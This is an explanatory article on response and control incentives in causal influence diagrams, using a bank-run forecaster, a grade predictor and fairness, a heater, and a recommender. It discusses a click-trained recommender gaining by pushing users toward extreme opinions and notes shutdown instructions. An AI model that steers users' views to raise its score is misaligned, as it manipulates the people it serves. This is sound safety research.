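# Response incentives and control incentives: tracking the world versus steering it

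## What a system observes, decides and is scored on

Response incentives and control incentives are concepts from AI safety research. An AI system's objective is the score that developers train it to maximise. The objective creates a response incentive on a feature of the world if the best decision depends on that feature, so the system has to track it, as a thermometer tracks temperature. The objective creates a control incentive if the system can score higher by influencing the feature, as a heater changes temperature.

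An old argument about AI design is whether to build tools, which supply information or answers and leave people to act, or agents, which pursue outcomes themselves. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual reasons for thinking tools are safer, which are that a question-answering system affects the world only through its answers and that its builders can avoid giving it long-term goals. Those reasons are weaker if the scoring method can reward the system for changing the world through its answers.

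In this literature, "incentive" is a technical term for what the highest-scoring behaviour under an objective does. A system can have incentives without feeling any motive. For example, a program that picks the most profitable of ten prices has incentives. Papers often describe what a system "wants" to know or control, which is shorthand for the same thing.

### The diagram, and a bank that may suffer a run

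The standard tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes are a system's decisions and some are the scores it has to maximise. The remaining nodes, called chance nodes, stand for whatever else the modeller includes, such as the weather or a person's opinion. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows may never form a loop. Arrows into a decision are called information links and show what the system observes before deciding. The system does not observe other variables before that decision, though it may still be able to infer something about them. A directed path is a route through the graph that follows the arrows forwards at every step.

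*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, contains a diagram of a single step of a system acting on its environment. A heater controller fits this diagram. The current temperature and the heater setting, which is the decision, both have arrows to the temperature in an hour, which has an arrow to the score. An information link runs from the current temperature to the heater setting. A directed path therefore runs from the heater setting, through the later temperature, to the score.

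Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, a rush of depositors to withdraw their money at once. Let N be 1 if the bank would suffer a run if left alone, which has probability 0.3, and 0 otherwise. The system observes an indicator G, such as a figure for recent withdrawals, that matches N 90% of the time whether N is 0 or 1. It then issues a forecast D, where 1 means "run" and 0 means "no run". X is what actually happens to the bank, and the score U is 1 if D matches X and 0 otherwise.

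In the sealed version of the example, the forecast stays in an envelope that nobody opens until the matter is resolved. Depositors can't react to it, so X equals N. In the diagram, arrows run from N to G and X, an information link runs from G to D, and arrows run from D and X to U. There is no arrow from D to X because the sealed forecast can't affect X.

A policy is a rule that turns observations into a decision, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected score. Since G and D have two values each, the forecaster has only four policies that do not involve chance: always forecast "no run", always forecast "run", repeat the indicator, or reverse it.

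| N | G | Probability | Score if D = G | Score if always "no run" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| | | **Expected score** | **0.9** | **0.7** |

Always forecasting "run" scores 0.3, and forecasting the opposite of the indicator scores 0.1. Randomising between policies only averages their scores, so no policy beats D = G. Without the indicator, the forecaster's best policy is to always forecast "no run", which scores 0.7. Decision analysts call the 0.2 difference between this score and that of D = G the value of information of G.

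Whether the best policy uses the indicator depends on the probabilities as well as the graph. An indicator reading of 1 is right with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. Since that is more than half, the forecaster does best to believe it. If runs are rarer, with N equal to 1 only 5% of the time, and the graph and everything else stay the same, a reading of 1 is right only about a third of the time. The constant forecast "no run" then scores 0.95, and the best policy ignores the indicator.

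### Setting a variable, and rerunning a case

We can find out what a variable affects in a causal model by intervening on it, which means setting it to a chosen value, overriding its ordinary causes and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Observing that G is 1 raises the probability of a run from 0.3 to 0.79. Forcing G to 1 by tampering with the withdrawal figures leaves the probability at 0.3, because nothing about the bank has changed. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a lawn whose sprinkler has a 50% chance of being on. Seeing healthy grass raises that chance to 90%, but transplanting healthy grass onto the lawn leaves it at 50%.

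The same holds for the forecast itself. Under the policy D = G, an outsider who secretly opened the envelope and found "run" would be right to put the chance of a run at 79%. If the outsider instead replaced the forecast with a slip reading "run", the chance would stay at 30%. Like a thermometer, the sealed forecast tracks what happens at the bank without affecting it.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in an explainer on incentives, specify that the interventions used to test what a decision responds to come after the choice of policy, so the system cannot adapt its policy to them. If the indicator jams at 1, the forecaster keeps forecasting "run" and its expected score drops to 0.3. If developers retrained the forecaster with the jammed indicator, it would learn to ignore it and its expected score would return to 0.7. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent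 Knowledge*, study systems that do adapt. In their example, an AI weather reporter learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed. If its answers are checked against a different station, a capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other measurements. They call their systems agents but note that their results apply equally to non-agentic ones. A decision node assumes only an output and a score that depends on it.

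A counterfactual is more demanding than an intervention because it reruns one particular case with one thing changed and all the randomness held fixed. Suppose the bank was heading for a run, the indicator caught it, and the forecast was right, so N, G, D, X and U were all 1. If N is set to 0, the indicator, still accurate, reads 0, the forecast is "no run", no run occurs, and the score is still 1. If only G is set to 0, the forecast is "no run" but the run still happens, and the score is 0.

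Holding the luck fixed requires a model of where it enters. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use a structural causal influence model in *Agent Incentives*. Every node except the decision is a fixed function of its direct causes and a private random input, and the policy supplies the function for the decision. The private inputs can distinguish indicators that produce the same frequencies. Suppose one indicator misprints 10% of the time, while another works 80% of the time, sticks at 1 for 10% and sticks at 0 for the remaining 10%. Both match N 90% of the time, and forcing N to either value produces the same frequencies of G in both. But when N and the reading are both 1, as in the case just described, setting N to 0 is certain to change the misprinting indicator's reading, whereas the other has a one-in-nine chance of having been stuck at 1 and so still reading 1. The bank's indicator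 is the misprinting kind. Carey constructs two sprinkler models that differ in the same way.

He also reports the objection that no experiment, even in principle, can test the assumptions needed to calculate counterfactuals that compare one case under incompatible interventions. The objection is weaker for the AI system's side of the diagram, since a developer can rerun the same program on a changed input with the same random seed, but nobody can do that with the depositors.

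### When an observation brings no news

An observation can improve the forecast only if it adds information, beyond what the other observations provide, about something the score depends on. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an app that recommends a calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The app cannot measure physical activity directly, so the step count from a fitness tracker is useful as a proxy. An estimate of walking distance computed only from the step count is useless if the app already has the step count. In the bank example, a newsletter's verdict depends only on the indicator G and the editor's mood, so the newsletter is useful only to a forecaster that does not observe G.

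D-separation is the graphical test for whether one variable can carry information about another. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain, influence runs only forwards along an arrow, but information can flow in both directions, so wet ground is evidence of rain without causing it. The test therefore involves tracing every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checking each node along the way.

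Observing a node blocks a route if the arrows run straight through that node or fan out from it. The newsletter's route to the outcome X goes back through G to N and then forward to X, so observing G blocks it. The route from G to X passes through N, which the forecaster does not observe, so it stays open. If the forecaster could observe N, the indicator would be as useless as the newsletter.

The rule reverses where two arrows meet head to head. The route starts out blocked, and observing the meeting point or anything downstream of it opens the route. In the textbook example, either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off a house alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

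If every route between two variables is blocked, they are independent whatever the probabilities in the model. If a route is open, they are dependent for some choices of probabilities but may be independent for others. Even dependence does not guarantee that an observation improves the score. In the rare-run case, the indicator still gave information about the bank, but the best forecast ignored it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues therefore could not rely on the known results on d-separation alone. They also had to prove that whenever the graph leaves a route open from an observation to a score the decision can affect, the observation raises the best attainable score in some model with that graph.

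### From decision aid to prediction

Influence diagrams were first developed to help people make decisions. Shachter's *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference*, from the mid-1980s, traces them to Miller, Merkofer and Howard in 1976 and to an extension by Howard and Matheson in 1981. He valued them because experts could read them and computers could solve them. His arrows record which probabilities depend on which and, he warned, "do not represent causality". His method for finding the best decision reverses them where convenient by applying Bayes' theorem. This is harmless when the aim is to choose well, but such diagrams could not answer the thermometer question, because an arrow from the indicator to the bank's condition would be as legitimate as one the other way, and a directed path would no longer show what affects what.

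The causal version of the influence diagram came from Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 paper *A Decision-Based View of Causality*. Their example is a bet on a fair coin. If the diagram leaves out the coin, the chance of winning is one half whichever side the bettor picks, so an ordinary influence diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning, even though the choice of side decides who wins on a given toss. A causal influence diagram must include that arrow. Their 1995 sequel, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, put influence diagrams into a form that can answer counterfactual questions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that this form handles only counterfactuals downstream of a decision. Asking whether the forecast would have been different had the bank been sound means changing something upstream of the decision, so they require every arrow in the graph to be causal.

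Howard and Shachter intended the diagram for a decision-maker looking for the best choice. The larger change Everitt, Carey and colleagues made was to use the best choice to predict what a machine-learning system will do after training on an objective. Developers are well placed to make this prediction because they pick the inputs and the score, which determine many of the arrows. Carey adds that the analysis suits trained systems better than people, since a training objective is an explicit formula and nobody has one for a person.

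The prediction depends on the assumption that training gets close to an optimal policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues present incentives as one influence on a system's behaviour, alongside its computational limits and the choice of learning algorithm. A bank-run forecaster whose training stops too early may never learn to use the indicator, even though the objective rewards following it.

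## Response incentives and the test for them

If the bank-run forecaster learns the best policy, D = G, its forecast depends on the indicator's reading and, through the reading, on the condition of the bank. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "response incentive" for this kind of dependence. The term is meant to cover changes in the world that a decision has "both ability and interest in responding to", so a change must be able to affect the decision, and responding to it must improve the score.

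In one example, a lecturer who wants the students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, which affects attendance, so this number has a response incentive. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, but these have no response incentive because they have nothing to do with the test. Illness among the students would affect attendance, but it has no response incentive because the lecturer can't know about it in advance.

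### The definition

Let ε be one complete setting of the model's private random inputs, in other words the luck in a single case. D(ε) is the decision in that case, and D_x(ε) is the decision in the same case after the intervention do(X = x). A policy responds to X if D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for at least one x and one ε. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In symbols:

∀ optimal π*, ∃ x, ε such that D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) under π*.

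In the bank example, where a run has a probability of 0.3, D = G is the only optimal policy, so we only need to check that one. In the earlier case where the indicator caught a coming run, setting either N or G to 0 changed the forecast, so both have response incentives. The outcome X has none, because forcing it to a different value doesn't change the sealed forecast. The forecast matches X 90% of the time only because both depend on N. In everyday speech, the forecaster tracks both the bank's condition and the outcome, but of the two it responds only to the condition.

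The word "every" matters when policies tie for the best score. Suppose a run has probability 0.1 and everything else stays the same. A reading of 1 is then right half the time, so repeating the indicator and always forecasting "no run" both score 0.9. A forecaster that repeats the indicator responds to G, but it could score just as well by ignoring G, so G has no response incentive. If the definition required only that some optimal policy respond, it would include responses that neither raise nor lower the score.

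Under the strict wording, an input can lack a response incentive because another input duplicates it. Suppose the forecaster reads the indicator from two screens that always show the same number. One optimal policy copies the left screen and ignores the right one, and another does the reverse. Neither screen has a response incentive, even though a forecaster must use at least one of them to get the best score. Carey later extended the definition to sets of variables. Under the extended definition, the pair of screens has a response incentive, since changing both numbers changes the forecast under every optimal policy.

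### The test

Finding every optimal policy takes the full set of probabilities. The graphical test needs only the arrows, but its result is weaker. It determines whether at least one model with a given diagram has a response incentive on X, in which case the diagram "admits" a response incentive on X. Everitt, Carey and colleagues set out the three-step test for a diagram with one decision.

1. Take each observation W in turn and use d-separation to check whether W can carry news about the score, given the decision and all the other observations. Only scores that the decision can affect count. If every route is blocked, W is nonrequisite. In symbols, W ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {W}, where Pa_D is the set of observations and U_D is the set of scores downstream of the decision. Otherwise W is a requisite observation.
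2. Delete the information links from all the nonrequisite observations. The result is the minimal reduction of the diagram.
3. Look for a directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if there is such a path, and otherwise no model with that diagram has one.

Suppose the forecaster observes both the indicator G and the newsletter. The newsletter is nonrequisite because the forecaster already has G, so the second step deletes its link and keeps the indicator's. In the reduced diagram, N and G have directed paths to D, but the newsletter, the editor's mood and the outcome do not.

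### Why the test works

The test is sound, meaning that when it rules out a response incentive, no model with that diagram has one. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove this by taking any optimal policy and building a copy that uses fixed values in place of the nonrequisite observations. In the bank example, the copy might act as if the newsletter always predicted a run. Given G, the newsletter carries no information about the score, so a forecast that is best when the newsletter predicts a run is also best when it does not. The copy is therefore optimal too. If X can reach the decision only through links that the copy ignores, the copy does not respond to X. One optimal policy that does not respond to X is enough to rule out a response incentive.

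Observations that are useless one at a time might still be useful together. For example, the forecaster could do without either of the two screens as long as it had the other. D-separation avoids this problem because it depends on the arrows and not the numbers. If the forecaster observes only the screens and not G itself, the route from each screen back through G to the bank's condition stays open, so the test keeps both links. In general, if a diagram blocks every route from each of two observations to the score, given the other observation, it also blocks every route from the pair.

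The test is also complete, meaning that no other test could rule out more from the arrows alone. Whenever the reduced diagram has a directed path from X to D, the remaining details of the model can be chosen so that X has a response incentive. In a simple example, a coin S comes up 1 or −1 and the score is S × D, so the system has to match the coin. X is normally 1, and the system observes W = X × S. The best policy is D = W, which always scores 1. Setting X to 0 makes W 0, so the system learns nothing about the coin from it, and no policy can match the coin more than half the time. An optimal policy matched it every time before the intervention, so its decision must have changed in at least one case.

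The construction needs an extra step when the open path from W to the score contains two arrows that meet head to head. Suppose the system observes one coin, the score depends on a second coin, and another observation reveals only whether the two coins match. Neither observation alone gives any information about the second coin, but if each outcome is coded as 1 or −1, the product of the two observations is the second coin's value.

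### The grade predictor

Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply the test to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions that do not treat applicants differently because of their gender or race. In the deliberately simple diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The model observes the applicant's gender and high school and is scored on the accuracy of its prediction.

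The only arrow out of gender leads to the predicted grade, which is the decision. One path continues from there to accuracy, and the test blocks it by conditioning on the decision. The other path goes from the predicted grade back to the high school, then through education to the grade. The arrows from gender and the high school both point into the predicted grade, so conditioning on the decision opens this path, but observing the high school blocks it. Gender is therefore nonrequisite, and the test deletes its link to the predicted grade.

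The high school has an open path to accuracy through education and the grade, so its link to the predicted grade stays in the reduced diagram. That diagram has a directed path from race through high school to the predicted grade and therefore admits a response incentive on race, but it admits none on gender.

The diagram admits no response incentive on the grade, even though the grade is what the system predicts. If a registrar altered a student's final mark, the earlier prediction would not change. The diagram admits no response incentive on education either. A tutoring programme that improved a student's education without changing the school would raise the grade but not change the prediction. The predictor responds to the school because the school is a good sign of education, and it still bases its prediction on the school when the two don't match.

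Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race, because no path now leads from race to the predicted grade. But in this diagram the only remaining input is gender, which gives no information about grades, so the predictor can do no better than predict the same grade for every applicant.

### Incentives to be unfair

Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard in 2017 called counterfactual fairness. A policy meets it for a sensitive attribute A if, for every value a′ that the attribute could have had,

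Pr(D_a′ = d | o, a) = Pr(D = d | o, a),

where o stands for the system's observations. Among applicants with a given attribute and given observations, each decision must be as likely as it would have been if their attribute had been different. The intervention carries through to everything downstream. Some applicants would have attended a different school if their race had been different, so a predictor that relies on the school fails the standard.

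Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Counterfactual fairness concerns the probabilities of decisions, while a response incentive concerns the decision in each case, so the proof must connect the two. Suppose a predictor observes an applicant's group and tosses a coin to choose between two equally good predictions. Heads means one prediction for one group and the other for everyone else, and tails means the reverse. This policy is counterfactually fair because everyone has an even chance of each prediction. But it responds to the group, since changing the group changes the prediction whichever way the coin lands. The proof replaces the coin toss with a fixed rule for choosing among equally good decisions. The new policy scores just as well and doesn't respond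 to the group. So if any optimal policy is fair, some optimal policy does not respond to the attribute, and there is no response incentive. Conversely, a policy that never responds to an attribute is fair with respect to it.

The theorem separates unfairness that the objective requires from unfairness that is merely possible. Kusner and colleagues had shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if a directed path leads to it from the sensitive attribute. In the grade predictor, such paths lead from both race and gender. A predictor that picked up a chance pattern in a small training set could therefore be unfair with respect to gender, but this would not improve its expected accuracy. If knowing the school improves the best prediction, however, more training makes the predictor rely on the school, and the unfairness with respect to race remains.

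Some critics think that counterfactual fairness condemns too much. Carey and colleagues discuss this objection using a system that predicts an applicant's risk of a car accident from marital status and home address. Race affects the address, and the address affects how many accidents are recorded, so race has a response incentive. Marital status has none because it gives no information about accidents, and age has none because the system does not observe it or anything it affects. A critic might say that the address is a reasonable basis for predicting accidents, so race may acceptably influence the prediction through it. Other versions of the standard accordingly count only influence along causal paths judged unfair. The defence is weak here because Carey and colleagues assume that the address affects the recording of accidents and not the accidents themselves, so it would not help an insurer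 interested in real accidents.

### Information the system lacks

An observation is material if removing it lowers the best attainable score. A material observation supplies useful information and influences the decision under every optimal policy. Value of information extends usefulness to variables the system does not observe, and response incentives extend influence to variables further upstream.

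The value of information of an unobserved variable is how much the best attainable score rises when an information link is added from that variable to the decision. In the bank example, seeing the outcome X before forecasting would raise the score from 0.9 to 1, so X has a value of information of 0.1 but no response incentive. The calculation does not apply to variables the decision affects, because the added link would create a loop in the diagram.

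In the 2019 paper that preceded this work, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used positive value of information as one of their two kinds of incentive. Carey and colleagues objected that this overstates what shapes a system's behaviour. By that standard, a pilot has an incentive concerning the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair, because knowing the altitude would help. But the altitude cannot influence what the pilot does.

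The two versions of the grade predictor show how much the concepts can differ. In this table, "yes" means the diagram admits the property.

| Variable | Response incentive, school observed | Value of information, school observed | Response incentive, school hidden | Value of information, school hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | yes | no | no | yes |
| High school | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Education | no | yes | no | yes |
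| Grade | no | yes | no | yes |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |

When the predictor observes an applicant's school, learning the applicant's race would add nothing, because race affects grades only through the school. Race still influences the prediction through the school. When the school is hidden, race no longer influences the prediction, but knowing it would be useful because it gives some information about which school the applicant attended.

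Information about race would improve the redesigned predictor's predictions, and it can get in without anyone adding race to the inputs. A new input that correlates with race, such as a postcode, would be enough. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest checking value of information early in the design process to catch such problems.

Carey and colleagues also considered a looser standard, under which there is an incentive to be unfair only if the sensitive attribute has both a response incentive and positive value of information. Race never has both in the grade predictor, so both versions would pass. This standard may suit a university that regards the choice of school as a legitimate consideration and objects only if access to race itself would improve the predictions. It is too loose for a university that accepts counterfactual fairness, because the version that observes the school is counterfactually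 unfair whenever race actually has a response incentive.

### What a diagram admits and what a model has

A diagram can admit a response incentive even when a particular model with that diagram lacks one, as in the rare-run case. With an indicator that is right 90% of the time, G has a response incentive only if the probability of a run is between 0.1 and 0.9, but the test result is the same for any probability.

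The test can therefore rule out a response incentive, but otherwise it shows only that one is compatible with the diagram. Carey notes that we don't yet know how often an incentive that a diagram allows is actually present. He suggests that a proof might resemble the known d-separation result that two variables connected by an open route are dependent in almost all models with that diagram.

The bank example suggests that a result this strong would need conditions on the decision and the score. G has no response incentive whenever the probability of a run is below 0.1, so such models are not rare coincidences. They arise because the forecast can take only two values, so weak evidence may not be enough to change it. Suppose instead that the forecaster states the probability of a run to the nearest whole percent and loses points according to the square of its error. Its best policy is then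 to report the probability as accurately as it can. If runs have a probability of 0.05, it should answer 32% when the indicator reads 1 and 1% when it reads 0. G therefore has a response incentive, although a forecaster limited to "run" and "no run" would ignore G.

Even a conclusive answer depends on the arrows being right. The test would wrongly rule out a response incentive on N if someone drew the arrow between the bank's condition and the indicator backwards. Carey gives a pair of diagrams that differ in this way. Leaving out an arrow can also produce a wrong answer. If gender did affect grades, perhaps through the subjects that students choose, it would be a requisite observation and the conclusion about gender would be reversed.

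Carey thinks the test is most useful to people who know what affects what but not the numbers. Someone with plenty of experimental data could measure properties such as counterfactual fairness directly. He also shows that the test can rule out response incentives in systems that make several decisions, by treating every decision except one as a chance node and running the test on the remaining one.

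### How strongly, and how well, the system responds

The test gives a yes or no answer, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The definition is also yes or no, since a policy responds to a variable even if the variable changes only one decision in a million. When a run has a probability of 0.3, any indicator that is right more than 70% of the time has a response incentive. Ignoring an indicator that is right 90% of the time lowers the forecaster's expected utility by 0.2, while ignoring one that is right 71% of the time lowers it by only 0.01, so an imperfectly trained forecaster is more likely to ignore the weaker indicator.

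The definition also does not require the response to be sensible. Suppose the newsletter's editor is in a bad mood 10% of the time, regardless of the state of the bank. The editor always predicts a run when in a bad mood, and otherwise repeats the indicator's reading. If the forecaster observes only the newsletter, its best policy is to repeat the newsletter's prediction, which scores 0.84. Putting the editor in a bad mood on a day when the indicator reads 0 changes the forecast to "run". The editor's mood therefore has a response incentive, even though it has no connection with the bank.

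If the forecaster also observes the editor's mood, its best policy is to repeat the newsletter on good days and forecast "no run" on bad ones, which raises its score to 0.88. The mood still has a response incentive, but a bad mood can now change the forecast only from "run" to "no run". The test does not distinguish a design in which the mood corrupts the forecast from one in which the forecaster corrects for the mood. Similarly, a response incentive on a shutdown instruction does not guarantee obedience, because a system that did the opposite of every instruction would also be responding to it.

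## Control incentives and how they differ from response incentives

Control incentives concern a decision's effects, whereas response incentives concern what influences the decision. The oldest control incentive concept is the value of control, which measures how much a system would gain from setting a variable. The value of information similarly measures how much it would gain from observing a variable.

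Everitt, Carey and colleagues interpret "setting" broadly. The system may replace the rule that determines the variable with any other rule that uses the same direct causes. If g is the new rule and U_g is the score when X follows it, the value of control of X is

max_{π, g} E_π[U_g] − max_π E_π[U].

The sealed forecaster's best score is 0.9. If it could set the outcome X, it could make the run happen, forecast "run" and score 1, so X has a value of control of 0.1. The same is true of the bank's condition N. The indicator G also has a value of control of 0.1, but its gain comes from better information, since a rule that made G match N every time would make every forecast right. Fixing G at one reading would make it uninformative.

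The graphical test reuses the minimal reduction, the diagram without the links from nonrequisite observations. A diagram admits positive value of control for a variable if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from that variable to a score. The path may bypass the decision, as the one from N through X does, or pass through it, as the one from G does. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast and seeing whether the newspaper has come. He would gain from controlling the weather or making the forecast more accurate, but not from controlling the newspaper. The newspaper could affect the grass only by changing his decision, and he has no reason to base his decision on it.

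Mr Jones can't control the weather. Carey and colleagues therefore object to treating value of control as an incentive, as they did with value of information. A chess program would gain from setting its opponent's next action to "resign", even when it has no means of doing so. By this standard, it has an incentive concerning its opponent's resignation in every game it plays, which doesn't help us predict its moves. Value of control is still useful as a warning, since it identifies the variables that a system could profit from influencing if someone gave it the means. The outcome X would be one of them if the bank's depositors could read the forecast.

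### Two copies of the decision

The control incentive adds the requirement that the system's own decision can influence the variable. Comparing the scores of two decisions is not enough to test for this, because a decision may affect the score in several ways at once. In Carey and colleagues' example of the lecturer, putting a lecture online affects students' test results partly through attendance and partly in other ways. To isolate the effect through attendance, they imagine that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture had gone online.

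In general, let X_d be the value that X would have taken in a particular case if the decision had been d. Then U_{X_d} is the score in that case if the decision stays as it was, but X takes the value X_d. This is called a nested counterfactual, because the value given to X in one hypothetical comes from another. X has a control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible set of observations o and some alternative decision d for which the expected score changes:

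∀ optimal π*, ∃ o, d such that E_π*[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining that the system has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy while holding the second fixed changes the expected score, X has a control incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, because controlling X is a means to a better score.

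Suppose a recommender chooses between a news post and an outrage post for a user with moderate opinions, and its score is the number of clicks. The news post leaves the user's opinions moderate, and the outrage post makes them extreme. A user with extreme opinions clicks three more times than a moderate one, whichever post is on the screen. Apart from its effect on opinions, the outrage post is duller than the news post. The table gives the clicks for a slightly dull outrage post and a very dull one.

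| Post | User's opinions | Clicks, slightly dull outrage post | Clicks, very dull outrage post |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | moderate | 5 | 5 |
| Outrage | extreme | 7 | 4 |
| News | extreme | 8 | 8 |
| Outrage | moderate | 4 | 1 |

Only the combinations in the top two rows can actually occur. The others are the hypothetical cases that the definition needs.

If the outrage post is slightly dull, the recommender does best by showing it, which gets 7 clicks. Suppose we keep the outrage post on the screen but give the user the opinions the news post would have produced. The clicks drop to 4. The recommender therefore gets its best score by making the user more extreme, so the user's opinions have a control incentive.

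If the outrage post is very dull, the best choice is the news post, which gets 5 clicks. Keeping the news post but giving the user extreme opinions raises the clicks to 8. The expected score changes again, so the opinions still have a control incentive, even though the best policy doesn't change them. The recommender would gain from more extreme opinions, but showing the only post that produces them would lose more clicks than it gains.

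A control incentive is therefore weaker evidence of steering than its name suggests. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe it as covering the variables that an agent is "both able and willing to control". That description fits the slightly dull post. It doesn't fit the very dull one, because the recommender could use that post to change the user's opinions but would lose more score than it gained. The definition establishes that the decision's effect on the variable matters to the score, but whether the system will act on this also depends on the decision's other effects.

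### The test and its proof

A diagram with one decision D admits a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D to a score that passes through X or ends there. Unlike the response test, this test does not need the minimal reduction, because the reduction deletes only arrows into D, and a directed path that starts at D cannot return to it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues give a short proof that the test is sound. If no directed path runs from D through X to a score, then either no directed path leads from D to X or none leads from X to a score.

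1. If no path leads from D to X, changing the decision can't change X. X_d is the same as X in every case, so giving X the value X_d changes nothing.
2. If no path leads from X to a score, no change to X can change the score, whatever value X_d takes.

Either way, U_{X_d} equals U, so their averages are equal too. The argument does not depend on the policy being optimal, so it also applies to a badly trained system. If no path runs from the decision through X to the score, the system cannot change its score by influencing X.

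The proof of completeness takes a path from D through X to a score and constructs a model in which D is 0 or 1, every variable after D on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The score then equals the decision, so the best policy is D = 1, which scores 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, that 0 would carry through to the score. The expected score would fall from 1 to 0, so X has a control incentive in this model.

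In the sealed bank example, the only arrow out of the forecast leads to the score. X, N and G therefore have no control incentive, even though X has a value of control of 0.1. The score does have one, because when the indicator reads 1, the forecast "run" has an expected score of 0.79 and "no run" would have 0.21. The score has a control incentive in any problem where some available choice does worse than the best one, so this is no cause for alarm.

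### The recommender's two sets of opinions

Everitt, Carey and colleagues give a fuller diagram of a recommender. The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the system observes before choosing posts. The posts and the original opinions both affect the user's later opinions, called the influenced opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions, and the score is the number of clicks.

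The influenced opinions are the only other variable on the directed paths from the posts to the clicks, so the diagram admits control incentives on the influenced opinions and on the clicks. It admits none on the original opinions or on the model of them, because the posts come too late to change either. All four variables admit positive value of control, which would wrongly suggest that the recommender had a reason to tamper with opinions that were settled before it chose the posts.

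The concern about influenced opinions is that a recommender might score higher by changing users, and not only by satisfying them. Carey and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system trained on clicks makes people more predictable so that it can send them things they will click on. Carey and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user might be easier to predict. The diagram doesn't show whether that is true, but it does show that nothing in the design rules it out. The problem lies in two arrows, from posts to influenced opinions and from influenced opinions to clicks. Designers can do little about the first as long as people read the posts, so Carey and colleagues propose changing the score to remove the second.

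The recommender has a response incentive on the user's original opinions, because its model of them contains information about the opinions the user will have when deciding whether to click. Designers want this incentive, because a recommender that ignored its users' interests would be useless.

Whether the response incentive is present depends on what else the system can do, because a system that can influence people strongly enough may not need to know anything about them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that observes whether a user prefers comedy or drama and can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that matches the preference, and also watches anything addictive. Showing what the user prefers gets the maximum score, but so does always showing addictive content. The preference therefore has no response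 incentive, because one of the best policies ignores it. If the designers removed the addictive content, the recommender would have to match the preference to get the maximum score, and the response incentive would appear.

### Why no variable has both incentives at one decision

Together, the tests for response incentives and control incentives imply that no variable can have both in a diagram with one decision.

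A variable X can't have both a response incentive and a control incentive. If X has a response incentive, then by the response test the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision D. The full diagram has that path too, because the reduction only deletes arrows. If X also has a control incentive, then by the control test the full diagram has a directed path from D to X. Together the two paths would form a loop, which a causal influence diagram can't contain. This holds for any choice of probabilities or scores, because the argument uses only the arrows.

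The definition of a response incentive covers only chance nodes, so neither the decision nor the score can have one.

This rule does not hold for value of control. The bank's condition N has a response incentive and a value of control of 0.1 in the same model. Someone who used "incentive to control" for both concepts could conclude that the forecaster has a reason to influence the condition it tracks. The forecaster would gain if the condition were different, but it can't change the condition, so the possible gain doesn't affect which forecast is best.

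A quantity that a system both tracks and steers has to appear in the diagram as two variables, one before the decision and one after it, as opinions do in the recommender's diagram and temperature does in the heater controller's. Suppose the room warms by 2 degrees in an hour if the heater is on and cools by 1 degree if it is off. The score is highest when the temperature in an hour is 20 degrees, and it falls by 1 for each degree of difference. If the room is now at 18 degrees, the best setting is "on", and if it is at 21, the best setting is "off". The current temperature has a response incentive because changing it changes the best decision. The later temperature has a control incentive because, if the room is at 18 now, replacing the later temperature of 20 with the 17 that "off" would have produced lowers the score by 3.

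| Incentives | Example | Path into the decision | Path from the decision to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | The bank's condition, with a sealed forecast | Condition → indicator → forecast | None through the condition |
| Control only | The user's opinions after seeing the posts | None | Posts → influenced opinions → clicks |
| Neither | What happens to the bank, with a sealed forecast | None | None through the outcome |
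| Both, at different times | Room temperature | Temperature now → heater setting | Heater setting → temperature in an hour → score |

The forecaster has neither a response incentive nor a control incentive on the bank's outcome, even though that outcome is what it has to predict. A prediction can be accurate without either incentive, and the same holds for the grade predictor and its students' grades.

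Drawing a single node for "temperature" or "opinions" hides this structure. An arrow from the node into the decision suggests that the system only tracks the variable, while an arrow from the decision to the node suggests that the system only steers it. To tell whether the system tracks or steers the variable, an analyst has to ask about it at a particular time.

### Several decisions

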